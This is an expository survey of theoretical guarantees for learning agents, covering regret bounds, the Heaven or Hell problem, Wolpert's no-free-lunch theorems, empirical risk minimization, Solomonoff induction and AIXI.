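# What guarantees of performance or safety a learning agent can have

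## What a guarantee for a learning agent says

A learning agent, such as a warehouse robot or a trading program, chooses actions in surroundings it does not fully know and uses what it observes to make better choices later. Most of the mathematics about such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that try to collect as much numerical reward as they can over time, and from the closely related field of online learning. A guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that, under certain assumptions about the surroundings, the agent will earn at least a given amount of reward, or that its probability of causing irreparable harm is at most a given value.

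These theorems are hard to prove because they must hold before anyone knows which environment the agent will face. An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. Otherwise it has to act to learn about the environment, and some of those actions may turn out badly.

### The agent and its environment

The standard model divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which is a number between 0 and 1 in most theorems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history $h_{<t}$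 is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

An environment is the corresponding rule for the other half of the loop. It gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action:

$$\nu(o_t, r_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$$

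This definition covers a wide range of environments, including random ones and ones where an action on the first day can determine the rewards a year later. Much of the literature studies narrower classes of environment. In a bandit, the next reward depends only on the latest action. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the current state, which the agent can see, and on its action.

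The value of a policy in an environment is the reward that the policy can expect to collect there, usually with less weight on later rewards:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\Big], \qquad \Gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t$$

The discount weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum $\Gamma$, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1. A prior is a weighting $w(\nu)$ of the possible environments that somebody fixes before any data arrive. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, require every environment in the class to have a positive weight and the weights to add up to at most 1. A policy's value under the prior is then a weighted average:

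$$V_w^\pi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi$$

Regret measures the shortfall against a benchmark. When the benchmark is the best policy for the true environment $\mu$, the regret over $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]$$

The first term is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of $\mu$. A learner cannot achieve zero regret because it has to use some steps to explore. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. In a bandit with $k$ arms, worst-case regret over $m$ pulls is on the order of $\sqrt{km}$. With ten arms and a million pulls, this is about 3,200, ignoring constants, or roughly 0.003 per pull.

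### The four parts of a guarantee

Leike states the general problem of reinforcement learning as choosing, for a given class of environments, a policy that maximizes expected reward in any environment of the class. He leaves this vague on purpose, since a policy that does better in some environments may do worse in others, and he gives no rule for trading these off. Turning the statement into a theorem requires settling four things.

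The class of environments can be as narrow as ten-armed bandits or as wide as every environment a computer could simulate. Theorems commonly assume that the class contains the true environment, an assumption called realizability. The benchmark is often the best policy for the true environment, but it can be less demanding, such as a mentor, a trusted policy (human or machine) that the agent can ask for an action.

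The same two policies can rank differently depending on how a guarantee treats the class of environments. For example, across three possible environments, one policy might have values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and another might have 0.5 in each. The second policy is better in the worst case, by 0.5 to 0, but the first is better on a plain average, by 0.6 to 0.5. With a prior that puts weight 0.6 on the third environment and 0.2 on each of the others, the second is better again, by 0.5 to 0.36. Theorists can apply the same treatments to regret. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the minimax optimal policy as the one with the smallest maximum regret over a class of models.

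Guarantees also differ in time scale. A bound for a given number of steps gives a figure that someone could use, while a limit theorem guarantees only that the shortfall vanishes eventually, which may take longer than anyone is prepared to wait. Discounting also sets a time scale. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 at each step, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight, so a policy can have a high value while doing terribly afterwards.

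A theorem by Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, has all four parts in plain view. The agent faces one of $N$ possible MDPs and may hand some of its decisions to an advisor. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, there is a policy for the agent such that

$$\mathrm{Reg}_k(\gamma) < C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4} \quad \text{for every } k = 1,\dots,N$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}_k$ is the gap in value between the best policy for process $k$ and the agent's policy, and $C$ is a constant. $\Xi$ depends on $N$, the number of actions, the quality of the advisor and the loss from non-fatal mistakes.

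| Part | In Kosoy's theorem |
|---|---|
| Class of environments | $N$ MDPs with the same finite sets of states and actions and the same rewards, each paired with a hypothesis about the advisor |
| Benchmark | The optimal policy for the true MDP |
| Treatment of the class | Worst case: the bound holds for every $k$ |
| Time scale | The discount factor, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a rough count of the steps that matter |

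Because of the fourth root, the bound shrinks slowly, and halving it requires a time scale sixteen times as long. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over the $N$ processes, which amounts to a uniform prior. Since no regret can be negative, none of the $N$ regrets can exceed $N$ times the average, so the worst-case bound is larger by a factor of $N$. This factor matters little with five hypotheses but makes the bound useless with a billion. The theorem also depends heavily on the advisor, who must never enter a trap (a situation with poor reward from which no later action can escape) and must have some minimum probability of choosing an optimal action.

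### Performance and safety

Kosoy's theorem is a performance guarantee: it bounds the gap between the agent's reward and a benchmark. A safety guarantee bounds the chance of an irreparable event. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study safety in a pure form. The agent's payoff in each round is the probability $p_t$ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its objective is the product

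$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds. Products are unforgiving. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them. Average risk per round is therefore the wrong thing to drive to zero. If the risk in each round is $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average vanishes as $T$ grows, and yet the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds vanishes too. The total risk has to go to zero, which is a much stiffer demand than sublinear regret.

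An agent can easily be safe but useless. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analyse an agent that can either commit to a task, for a reward of at most 1 and possibly a huge loss, or abstain, for a reward of 0. An agent that always abstains never comes to harm, but if committing would have earned a reward of 1 every time, its regret after $T$ rounds is $T$, the maximum possible when committing is harmless.

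An agent can perform well without being safe, most simply when its reward leaves out the harm. A delivery robot rewarded for each parcel can match the best possible policy exactly and still injure people, if injuries do not slow deliveries. Even when the reward does register a disaster, an agent can meet a performance benchmark after causing one. For example, an agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value still attainable *from its current position*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent in a trap meets this standard, since no policy could do better from there. They also prove a result about any agent that is certain to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, then with probability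 1 the agent either ends up destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, that inability would mean a severe loss of capacity.

Low regret does require safety, however, if the disaster lowers the reward and the benchmark is the best policy from the start. A trap that lowers reward by $c$ per step, which the agent enters early with probability $q$, adds about $qcm$ to its expected regret over $m$ steps, so regret can be sublinear only if $q$ goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut describe this as one of two main ways to model safe exploration. In this one, reward is the sole objective, and safety is necessary but not sufficient for earning it. The other imposes a constraint alongside the reward.

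A safety guarantee can also imply a performance guarantee, under much stronger conditions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for agents with access to a mentor, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the paper's general model also earns high reward in MDPs with irreversible moves. It adds that avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP generally does not guarantee high reward in that MDP.

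### The Heaven or Hell problem

All of this presupposes a good guarantee, and a small example shows that none is available without further assumptions. Leike credits the example to 2005 work by Marcus Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

There are two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and two possible environments. In $\mu_1$, taking $\alpha$ on the first step leads to a reward of 0 forever, and taking $\beta$ leads to a reward of 1 forever. In $\mu_2$, the rewards are swapped. Later actions don't affect the reward, and the agent can't tell before the first step which environment it is in.

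Let the learner take $\alpha$ with probability $p$. It has no history to go on at that point, so $p$ has to be the same number in both environments. Its values are

$$V_{\mu_1} = 1-p, \qquad V_{\mu_2} = p$$

and the smaller of the two is at most 1/2, whatever $p$ is. A learner that tosses a fair coin secures exactly 1/2. A learner that does not randomize has $p=0$ or $p=1$, and secures nothing: over $m$ steps its regret is 0 in one environment and $m$ in the other. The coin-tosser has an expected regret of $m/2$ in both. Regret is linear either way.

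More intelligence or computing power would not help, because the agent gets evidence about a choice only after making it. Osband and Van Roy (2016) note in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that, even if the agent knows the entire structure of the problem, no algorithm has an expected regret below half the number of steps when each action is equally likely to be the right one.

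Averaging value over the class does not solve the problem. With equal weights on $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, every learner has an average value of exactly 1/2. This is a small-scale version of the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learner beats another without assumptions. With a weight of 0.9 on $\mu_1$, a learner that takes $\beta$ has a prior-weighted value of 0.9. This is a guarantee, but only relative to the prior, because the same learner still gets 0 forever in $\mu_2$.

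The damage comes from ignorance and irreversibility together. If the agent could switch actions after seeing the first reward, its total regret would be at most 1, because it would abandon a bad action after one step. The problem gets worse with unbounded rewards. In the version Liaw and Plaut describe, one action has unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward, so choosing by coin toss no longer guarantees any minimum result.

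### Three ways out

Every useful guarantee needs an assumption that rules out the Heaven or Hell problem. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any error. This holds if the agent is periodically reset to the starting state, or if every state is reachable from every other. The agent could then leave hell, and a wrong first step would cause only a limited loss. Plaut and colleagues put theorems that measure regret relative to the agent's earlier errors in the same group. This approach seems to me the weakest in the taxonomy, because it changes how the agent is scored without making errors recoverable. An agent that walks into hell counts as a success, since every action there is as good as any other.

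A second way to get a guarantee is through prior knowledge, either of exactly which actions are catastrophic or of one policy that is fully safe. An agent that knows which action leads to hell can solve the two-action problem. Knowing a safe policy helps less, because the agent still has to find out whether any better policy is also safe.

The remaining option is outside help, such as a mentor the agent can ask. In the Heaven or Hell problem, asking a well-informed mentor one question reduces the regret to zero.

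These groups overlap. Kosoy treats a human advisor as a way to give the algorithm prior knowledge that is too complex or too intuitive to specify formally. Liaw and Plaut use no mentor, but they give their agent the prior knowledge that abstaining is always safe and that its existing policy works well on familiar inputs. They also assume that similar inputs bring similar rewards. Without the safe option to abstain, their agent would have to guess whenever an input is unfamiliar.

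## No learner is better than another without assumptions

The agent in the Heaven or Hell problem is helpless because it can't take back its first step. But even a learner that only has to predict, and whose wrong guesses do no lasting harm, has no guarantee without assumptions. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible worlds in which one makes fewer errors on new cases as worlds in which the other does. His results, the no-free-lunch theorems, formalize David Hume's eighteenth-century worry that past observations never logically guarantee anything about future ones.

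The theorems concern supervised learning, in which a learner learns from correctly labeled examples and then labels new cases, as a spam filter does. This is a special case of the agent's problem, where each action is a guess at a label and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. A guarantee that covered every environment would therefore have to cover supervised learning too.

### Wolpert's two theorems

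The sets of inputs and labels are both finite. The target function $f$ gives the correct label for every input and corresponds to an agent's environment. The learner sees a training set $d$ of $m$ labelled inputs and produces a hypothesis $h$, which is its guess at the label of every input. A loss function $L$ scores each guess. Zero-one loss, for example, is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

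Off-training-set error is the average loss on inputs that the learner has not seen:

$$C_{\text{OTS}}(f,h,d)=\frac{\sum_{q\notin d_X}\pi(q)\,L(h(q),f(q))}{\sum_{q\notin d_X}\pi(q)}$$

Here $d_X$ is the set of inputs in the training set, and $\pi(q)$ is the weight of input $q$ in the test. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) calls this measure neither right nor wrong. He uses it to separate recalling training examples from generalizing to new ones, which ordinary error rates combine.

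Both theorems require a homogeneous loss function, meaning that every guess has the same collection of losses across the possible true labels. Zero-one loss meets this requirement because, with ten labels for example, any guess has a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other nine. Squared error does not meet it. If the labels are 0, 1 and 2, a guess of 1 has an average squared error of 2/3 over the three labels, while a guess of 0 has 5/3, so a learner can do better by guessing the middle value even if it knows nothing about the true label.

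For homogeneous losses, Wolpert proves:

- **Sum over targets.** For a training set of size $m$, the sum $\sum_f P(C_{\text{OTS}}\mid f,m)$ over all target functions is the same for every learning algorithm.
- **Uniform prior.** If every target function has the same prior probability, $P(C_{\text{OTS}}\mid d)$ is the same for every learning algorithm, whatever the training set $d$.

These statements cover the whole distribution of errors, so a learner can't even get a smaller spread by accepting a worse average. They also assume that the labels of unseen inputs don't affect the labels in the training set.

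Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a short version of the proof, which works by counting, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With $n$ inputs, $k$ labels and $m$ inputs already seen, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. For any unseen input, each of the $k$ labels is correct in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions, so any guess is wrong in a fraction $1-1/k$ of them.

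The same kind of count gives the full distribution. Let $u=n-m$ be the number of unseen inputs. The number of functions that fit the data but disagree with $h$ on exactly $j$ unseen inputs is

$$\binom{u}{j}(k-1)^j$$

The expression does not contain the hypothesis $h$, so the choice of $h$ makes no difference. Under a uniform prior, all functions that fit the data remain equally probable after the learner has seen the data, which gives the uniform-prior theorem. Summing over all possible training sets gives the other theorem.

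Even in small problems, a very large number of functions can fit the known data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, with three known values: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these values. Equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible answers, including 0, which most people would guess.

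### Four inputs, two of them unseen

Let the inputs be four species of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous. A learner has found out that species 1 and 2 are edible. A sensible learner, which Wolpert calls the majority learner, predicts the commonest label so far, so it expects species 3 and 4 to be edible as well. The anti-majority learner predicts the rarest label and expects both to be poisonous. Four completions are possible:

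| Species 3 | Species 4 | Majority learner's error | Anti-majority learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | 0 | 1 |
| Edible | Poisonous | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Poisonous | Edible | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **1/2** |

A learner that calls species 3 edible and species 4 poisonous has errors of 1/2, 0, 1 and 1/2 in the same rows, which are the same four errors in a different order. Using the first two labels more cleverly cannot help, because all four completions agree on them. Every deterministic learner has an error of 0 on four of the 16 possible targets, 1/2 on eight and 1 on four.

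The result changes if the test includes all four species. Averaged over all targets, a learner that repeats the two labels it has seen then has an error of 1/4, and one that reverses them has an error of 3/4. Remembering labels therefore lowers the average error, but how a learner generalizes to the other two species does not affect it.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

The No Free Lunch theorems apply even to cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between learning methods. Cross-validation trains each method on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists with the same list of methods. One uses cross-validation, and the other uses anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method with the most errors. Each procedure is a fixed rule that turns a training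 set into a hypothesis, so the theorems cover both as learning algorithms. Averaged over all targets, the two scientists do equally well on new cases.

The perverse scientist does better in some worlds. Suppose the two methods on the list are the majority and anti-majority learners, every training example has the label 1, and every other input has the label 0. Cross-validation picks the majority learner, which is wrong about every new input, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority learner, which is right about all of them. The training data would be the same in a world where every label is 1.

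Hardly anyone would bet on the perverse scientist. Wolpert would not either, but he argues that the preference must rest on an assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down. He gives a formula for what a learner needs. The probability of an error of size $c$, given the data, is

$$P(c\mid d)=\sum_{f,h}P(h\mid d)\,P(f\mid d)\,M_{c,d}(f,h)$$

$P(h\mid d)$ describes the learner, $P(f\mid d)$ describes the world, and $M$ depends on the loss function and the test. Performance depends on how well the learner is aligned with the world, so studying the learner alone cannot show that it will do well.

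Experience of which methods work doesn't remove the need for assumptions because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, learning from that experience is itself a learning problem. If each past problem is treated as one data point, the same count shows that every possible next problem is equally well represented among the continuations. They extend the point to evolution with a toy model, in which each creature in an infinite population is wired to compute some function, and those that answer each day's question wrongly are killed. After three days, the survivors are right about three inputs. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, the survival rate on the fourth day is still no better than chance, so selection helps only if the population was biased to begin with.

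One objection to Wolpert's averages is that weighting all targets equally is itself an assumption. Wolpert disputes this, and another version of the theorem uses no weights.

### The worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, consider a learner that receives $m$ examples, drawn independently from a distribution $D$ over labelled inputs. Let $L_D(h)$ be the probability that a hypothesis $h$ mislabels a fresh input from $D$. Their theorem covers any learning algorithm $A$ for two labels, provided that $m$ is less than half the number of inputs. For each such algorithm there is a distribution $D$ that some function labels without any error, and yet

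$$P_{S\sim D^m}\big[L_D(A(S))\ge 1/8\big]\ \ge\ 1/7$$

So the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of having an error rate of 12.5% or more on a task that another learner could do perfectly.

To prove this, take $2m$ inputs, make them equally likely, and consider all $2^{2m}$ ways of labelling them. After $m$ draws, at least half of the inputs are still unseen. Averaged over the labellings, the learner is wrong about half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4. The worst labelling can't be better than the average one, so there is at least one labelling for which the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more. The last step turns this expectation into a probability. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, and if it were 1/8 or more with a probability below 1/7, its mean would be less than

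$$\tfrac17\cdot 1+\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac14$$

Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, provides a machine-checked proof, with an error strictly above 1/8.

The figures of 1/8 and 1/7 are low because the learner may see up to half of the inputs, far more than real learners see. If there are at least $k$ times as many inputs as examples, the worst-case expected error is at least $\frac12-\frac1{2k}$, which is 0.45 for $k=10$. Forty yes-or-no features make about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. With a million examples, for every learner there is some labelling on which its expected error is less than a millionth below 1/2, the error rate of random guessing, if it is below 1/2 at all.

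The worst-case theorem assumes less than Wolpert's and also establishes less. Its proof averages over labellings only to find one bad labelling, so it does not need to assume that all labellings are equally likely. But it does not show that all learners are equal. It shows that each learner fails on some task where another succeeds, which is compatible with one learner being better than another overall. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, cite results by Belot that give an example of this in predicting endless sequences. For every prediction method, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too, so no method is best.

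### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics of both versions, but they reject the conclusion that standard methods have no more justification than their opposites. They object that the theorems treat learning algorithms as "data-only", meaning functions of the data alone. Many methods in use also require a model, which states the user's assumptions about the problem, and produce no output without one. It makes little sense to ask whether such a method works in every world, but it is reasonable to demand that it make the best of whatever model the user supplies.

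Empirical risk minimization (ERM), perhaps the most standard method of all, meets this demand. Its model is a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$, a set of candidate classifiers, and it picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training set. If $\mathcal F$ is finite and the $n$ examples are independent draws from the same distribution, then for every distribution $D$

$$\mathbb E\big[L_D(\mathrm{ERM})\big]-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L_D(f)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{2n}}$$

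The bound holds because training errors are good estimates of true errors. For a single candidate, the training error is an average of $n$ independent draws and differs from the true error by roughly $1/\sqrt n$. Large deviations are so rare that the largest among all candidates grows only with the square root of $\ln|\mathcal F|$. The candidate with the lowest training error therefore has a true error close to that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.019, so if the best candidate has an error rate of 5%, ERM has an expected error rate of at most 6.9%.

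Risk maximization picks the candidate with the most training errors. The same argument, reversed, shows that its expected error rate is within the same margin of the *worst* candidate's. If that candidate has an error rate of 95%, risk maximization has an expected error rate of at least 93.1%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that nobody has formulated conditions under which risk maximization provably does better with the same model, and they doubt that anyone could. Cross-validation has a similar defence. In its simplest form, with half of the data for training and half for testing, its expected error exceeds that of the best of $M$ methods by at most $\sqrt{\ln M/n}$, while the expected error of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst method.

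These bounds seem to contradict Wolpert's result that ERM and risk maximization have the same average error of 1/2. The bounds are on error over all inputs, while Wolpert measures error only on unseen ones, but in large domains this difference is too small to explain the apparent conflict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that with forty binary features, equally likely inputs and a million examples, the two measures differ by less than one in a million in expectation.

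Their solution is that, under Wolpert's uniform prior, the best and worst candidates in the class both have error rates close to 1/2 whenever the bound is tight. ERM does find nearly the best candidate, but even the best is hardly better than a coin toss. In the mushroom example, with two candidates ("all edible" and "all poisonous") and two training examples, the bound is 0.42, which is too loose to guarantee much.

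Together, the bounds imply that ERM's expected error can exceed that of risk maximization by at most twice the margin, or about 0.037 with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples. Risk maximization's expected error can exceed ERM's by close to 1. Wolpert's averages come out equal because ERM does slightly worse in a great many worlds and much better in a few. He accepts that such asymmetries exist, but denies that they give a reason to prefer one algorithm under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, which weights each world by its probability.

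Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind fix the target and average over training sets, when in practice the learner knows the training set and is ignorant of the target. Without a prior over targets, a low training error, a simple hypothesis class and a large training set do not together entail that the error on new cases is probably low. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, concedes that a guarantee made before sampling supports a conclusion about the particular hypothesis chosen only with an extra step of reasoning, but he still counts the guarantee as a justification. Wolpert is right about the logic, but the same objection applies to every confidence interval in non-Bayesian statistics, and it is a poor reason for treating ERM as no better than risk maximization.

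### What the theorems leave standing

Guarantees are still possible under assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorems help to explain which assumptions are necessary. A class of classifiers "shatters" a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a class shatters a set of $2m$ inputs, their worst-case theorem applies within the class, so any learner with $m$ examples will fail on some target in it. The size of the largest set that a class shatters is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. With two labels and independent examples, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The class of axis-parallel rectangles in the plane is infinite but has a VC dimension of 4. The class of all functions on an infinite domain has an infinite VC dimension, so no amount of data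 makes it learnable.

So the class must be small enough, but that doesn't determine which class to use. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with their function on the numbers 0 to 18. In arithmetic modulo 19, the straight lines form a class of 361 functions, one of which fits the three known points and sends 0 to 0. The cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$ also form a class of 361 functions, one of which fits the same points but sends 0 to 9. Both classes have the same ERM bound. The cubics look contrived, but the theory gives no reason to prefer the lines.

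Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the model needs a justification, which will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and that this regress leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Their defence therefore shows that ERM is a good way to use a model, but leaves open whether the model is good. When the hypothesis class is small and the sample is large, a high training error can still show that a model is bad, because the training error is probably close to the true error.

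The defence is also weaker for deep learning, where it is hard to separate the method from the model. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so choosing one as the model assumes hardly anything about the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that the real bias lies in the training procedure, which tends to find solutions that are simple in some sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this kind of simplicity bias as a substantive assumption about which models are good, unlike the general advice to keep the model class small.

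ERM's guarantee also requires the examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. Sterkenburg describes this as a kind of assumption that nature is uniform. It may be reasonable in his example of photographs of fish from a fixed underwater camera. The condition matters especially for agents, because their actions affect which observations they get. A robot that stays out of a corridor after one bad experience collects no more examples from it, however long it runs.

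## Guarantees relative to a prior, and why every policy is Pareto optimal

Wolpert's learners tie because every target function has the same weight. The Bayesian approach breaks the tie with a prior that weights environments unequally. The agent maximizes expected reward under this prior, which guarantees that no other policy has higher expected reward under the same prior.

Such a guarantee is only as good as the prior. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed a prior that seemed to require almost no knowledge of the world. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. He called the resulting agent AIXI. This kind of prior works very well for a learner that only predicts, but it guarantees much less for an agent that acts, as Hutter later helped to prove.

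### Prediction with a simplicity prior

Hutter measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes this machine print $x$. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment $\mu$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

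Ray Solomonoff had turned this idea into a prior in the 1960s. Imagine feeding a universal machine $U$ a program made of coin tosses. The weight of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}\ \ge\ 2^{-K(x)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. The inequality holds because the shortest program for $x$ contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ on its own.

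Suppose a program of $K$ bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, such as the binary digits of pi. A predictor that always guesses the bit that $\xi$ makes more likely will make at most $K$ errors on the whole sequence. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the weight that $\xi$ gives the sequence so far falls by at least half. That weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below $2^{-K}$, so this can happen at most $K$ times.

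If the sequence is random, the natural benchmark is a predictor that knows the true distribution $\mu$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's bound for this case, which holds up to an additive constant:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The left side adds up infinitely many squared errors and still comes to a finite number, so the errors must shrink to zero (with probability 1). Hutter also bounds the cost of acting on these predictions. Let each prediction carry a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be the expected total loss of the predictor that knows $\mu$. The predictor that uses $\xi$ loses at most this much more:

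$$2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

For example, if $\mu$ has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the informed predictor has a total loss of 100,000 over a million predictions, the excess loss is at most about 18,000, or 0.018 per prediction. Regret is therefore sublinear even relative to a predictor that uses $\mu$ itself, and the bound assumes only that $\mu$ is computable. Hutter concluded that, computation aside, the problem of sequence prediction was solved. That is a major exception, because no program can calculate $K$ or $\xi$ exactly.

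### Why the choice of machine hardly matters for prediction

The length of a program depends on the language, so $K$ and $\xi$ depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_U(x)-K_{U'}(x)|\le c$$

To see why, take the shortest program for $x$ on $U'$ and put an interpreter in front of it that lets $U$ run programs written for $U'$. This gives a program for $x$ on $U$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. With interpreters of 2,000 bits, changing the machine moves the bound on the number of errors by at most 2,000, even over an infinite sequence. Leike and Hutter say that in this sense prediction works for any choice of machine.

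The constant can still be large. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large, though always finite. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the bound allows an error on each of the first $m$ guesses. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors trained to imitate $\xi$ to within an error of $\eta$. Judging such a predictor by another machine's prior adds a term of the order of $c+4^c\eta$ to its average-case bound. The factor $4^c$ is already about a million for $c=10$, so the theorem gives a useful bound only if the imitation is extremely accurate.

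Ebtekar and colleagues' practical answer is for everyone to agree on one standard machine that keeps the constants small. People could still write programs in their favourite languages by counting the interpreter as part of what they already know.

### AIXI

AIXI carries this prior over from prediction to action. Let $e_t$ stand for the observation and reward at step $t$. The mixture environment gives the probability of a series of such percepts when the agent takes a given series of actions:

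$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\nu$ (strictly, over a slightly larger class whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture. At each step it evaluates every possible sequence of future actions and percepts and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. After each percept, every environment's weight is scaled in proportion to the probability it gave that percept.

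AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. A simpler Bayesian agent shows why. Suppose slot machine A pays 0.5 at every step, and machine B pays either 1 every time, with probability 0.3, or nothing ever, with probability 0.7. With one step left, A is better, by 0.5 to 0.3. With ten steps left, trying B once and then choosing the better machine is worth

$$0.3\times 10+0.7\times 9\times 0.5=6.15$$

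while staying with A is worth 5. The agent therefore tries B. If a bad B would also shut down A for good, however, trying it would be worth only 3, and the agent would never touch it. Both decisions are correct under the prior.

Hutter wrote in 2003 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the more limited claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment.

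AIXI is not computable. Hutter's modified version considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, but its computation time is still of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. The theorems about AIXI therefore apply to an ideal agent, and they are of interest because they show what even unlimited computing power could guarantee.

### What Hutter proved for AIXI

AIXI has no counterpart to Solomonoff's bound, even where every mistake is harmless, as an example from Hutter shows. An environment gives a reward of 1 for a single correct password and 0 for anything else. If the password is 40 random bits long, the environment's complexity is about 40 bits plus a constant. A predictor that was told the correct bit after each guess would make at most about 40 errors, plus the same constant. The agent learns only that its whole guess was wrong. Whatever order it tries the passwords in,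 the correct one could be the last, after about 1.1 trillion failures. So no agent can have a useful bound on its errors that depends only on $K(\mu)$.

Irreversible mistakes, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, make things worse still. Hutter therefore looked for weaker properties.

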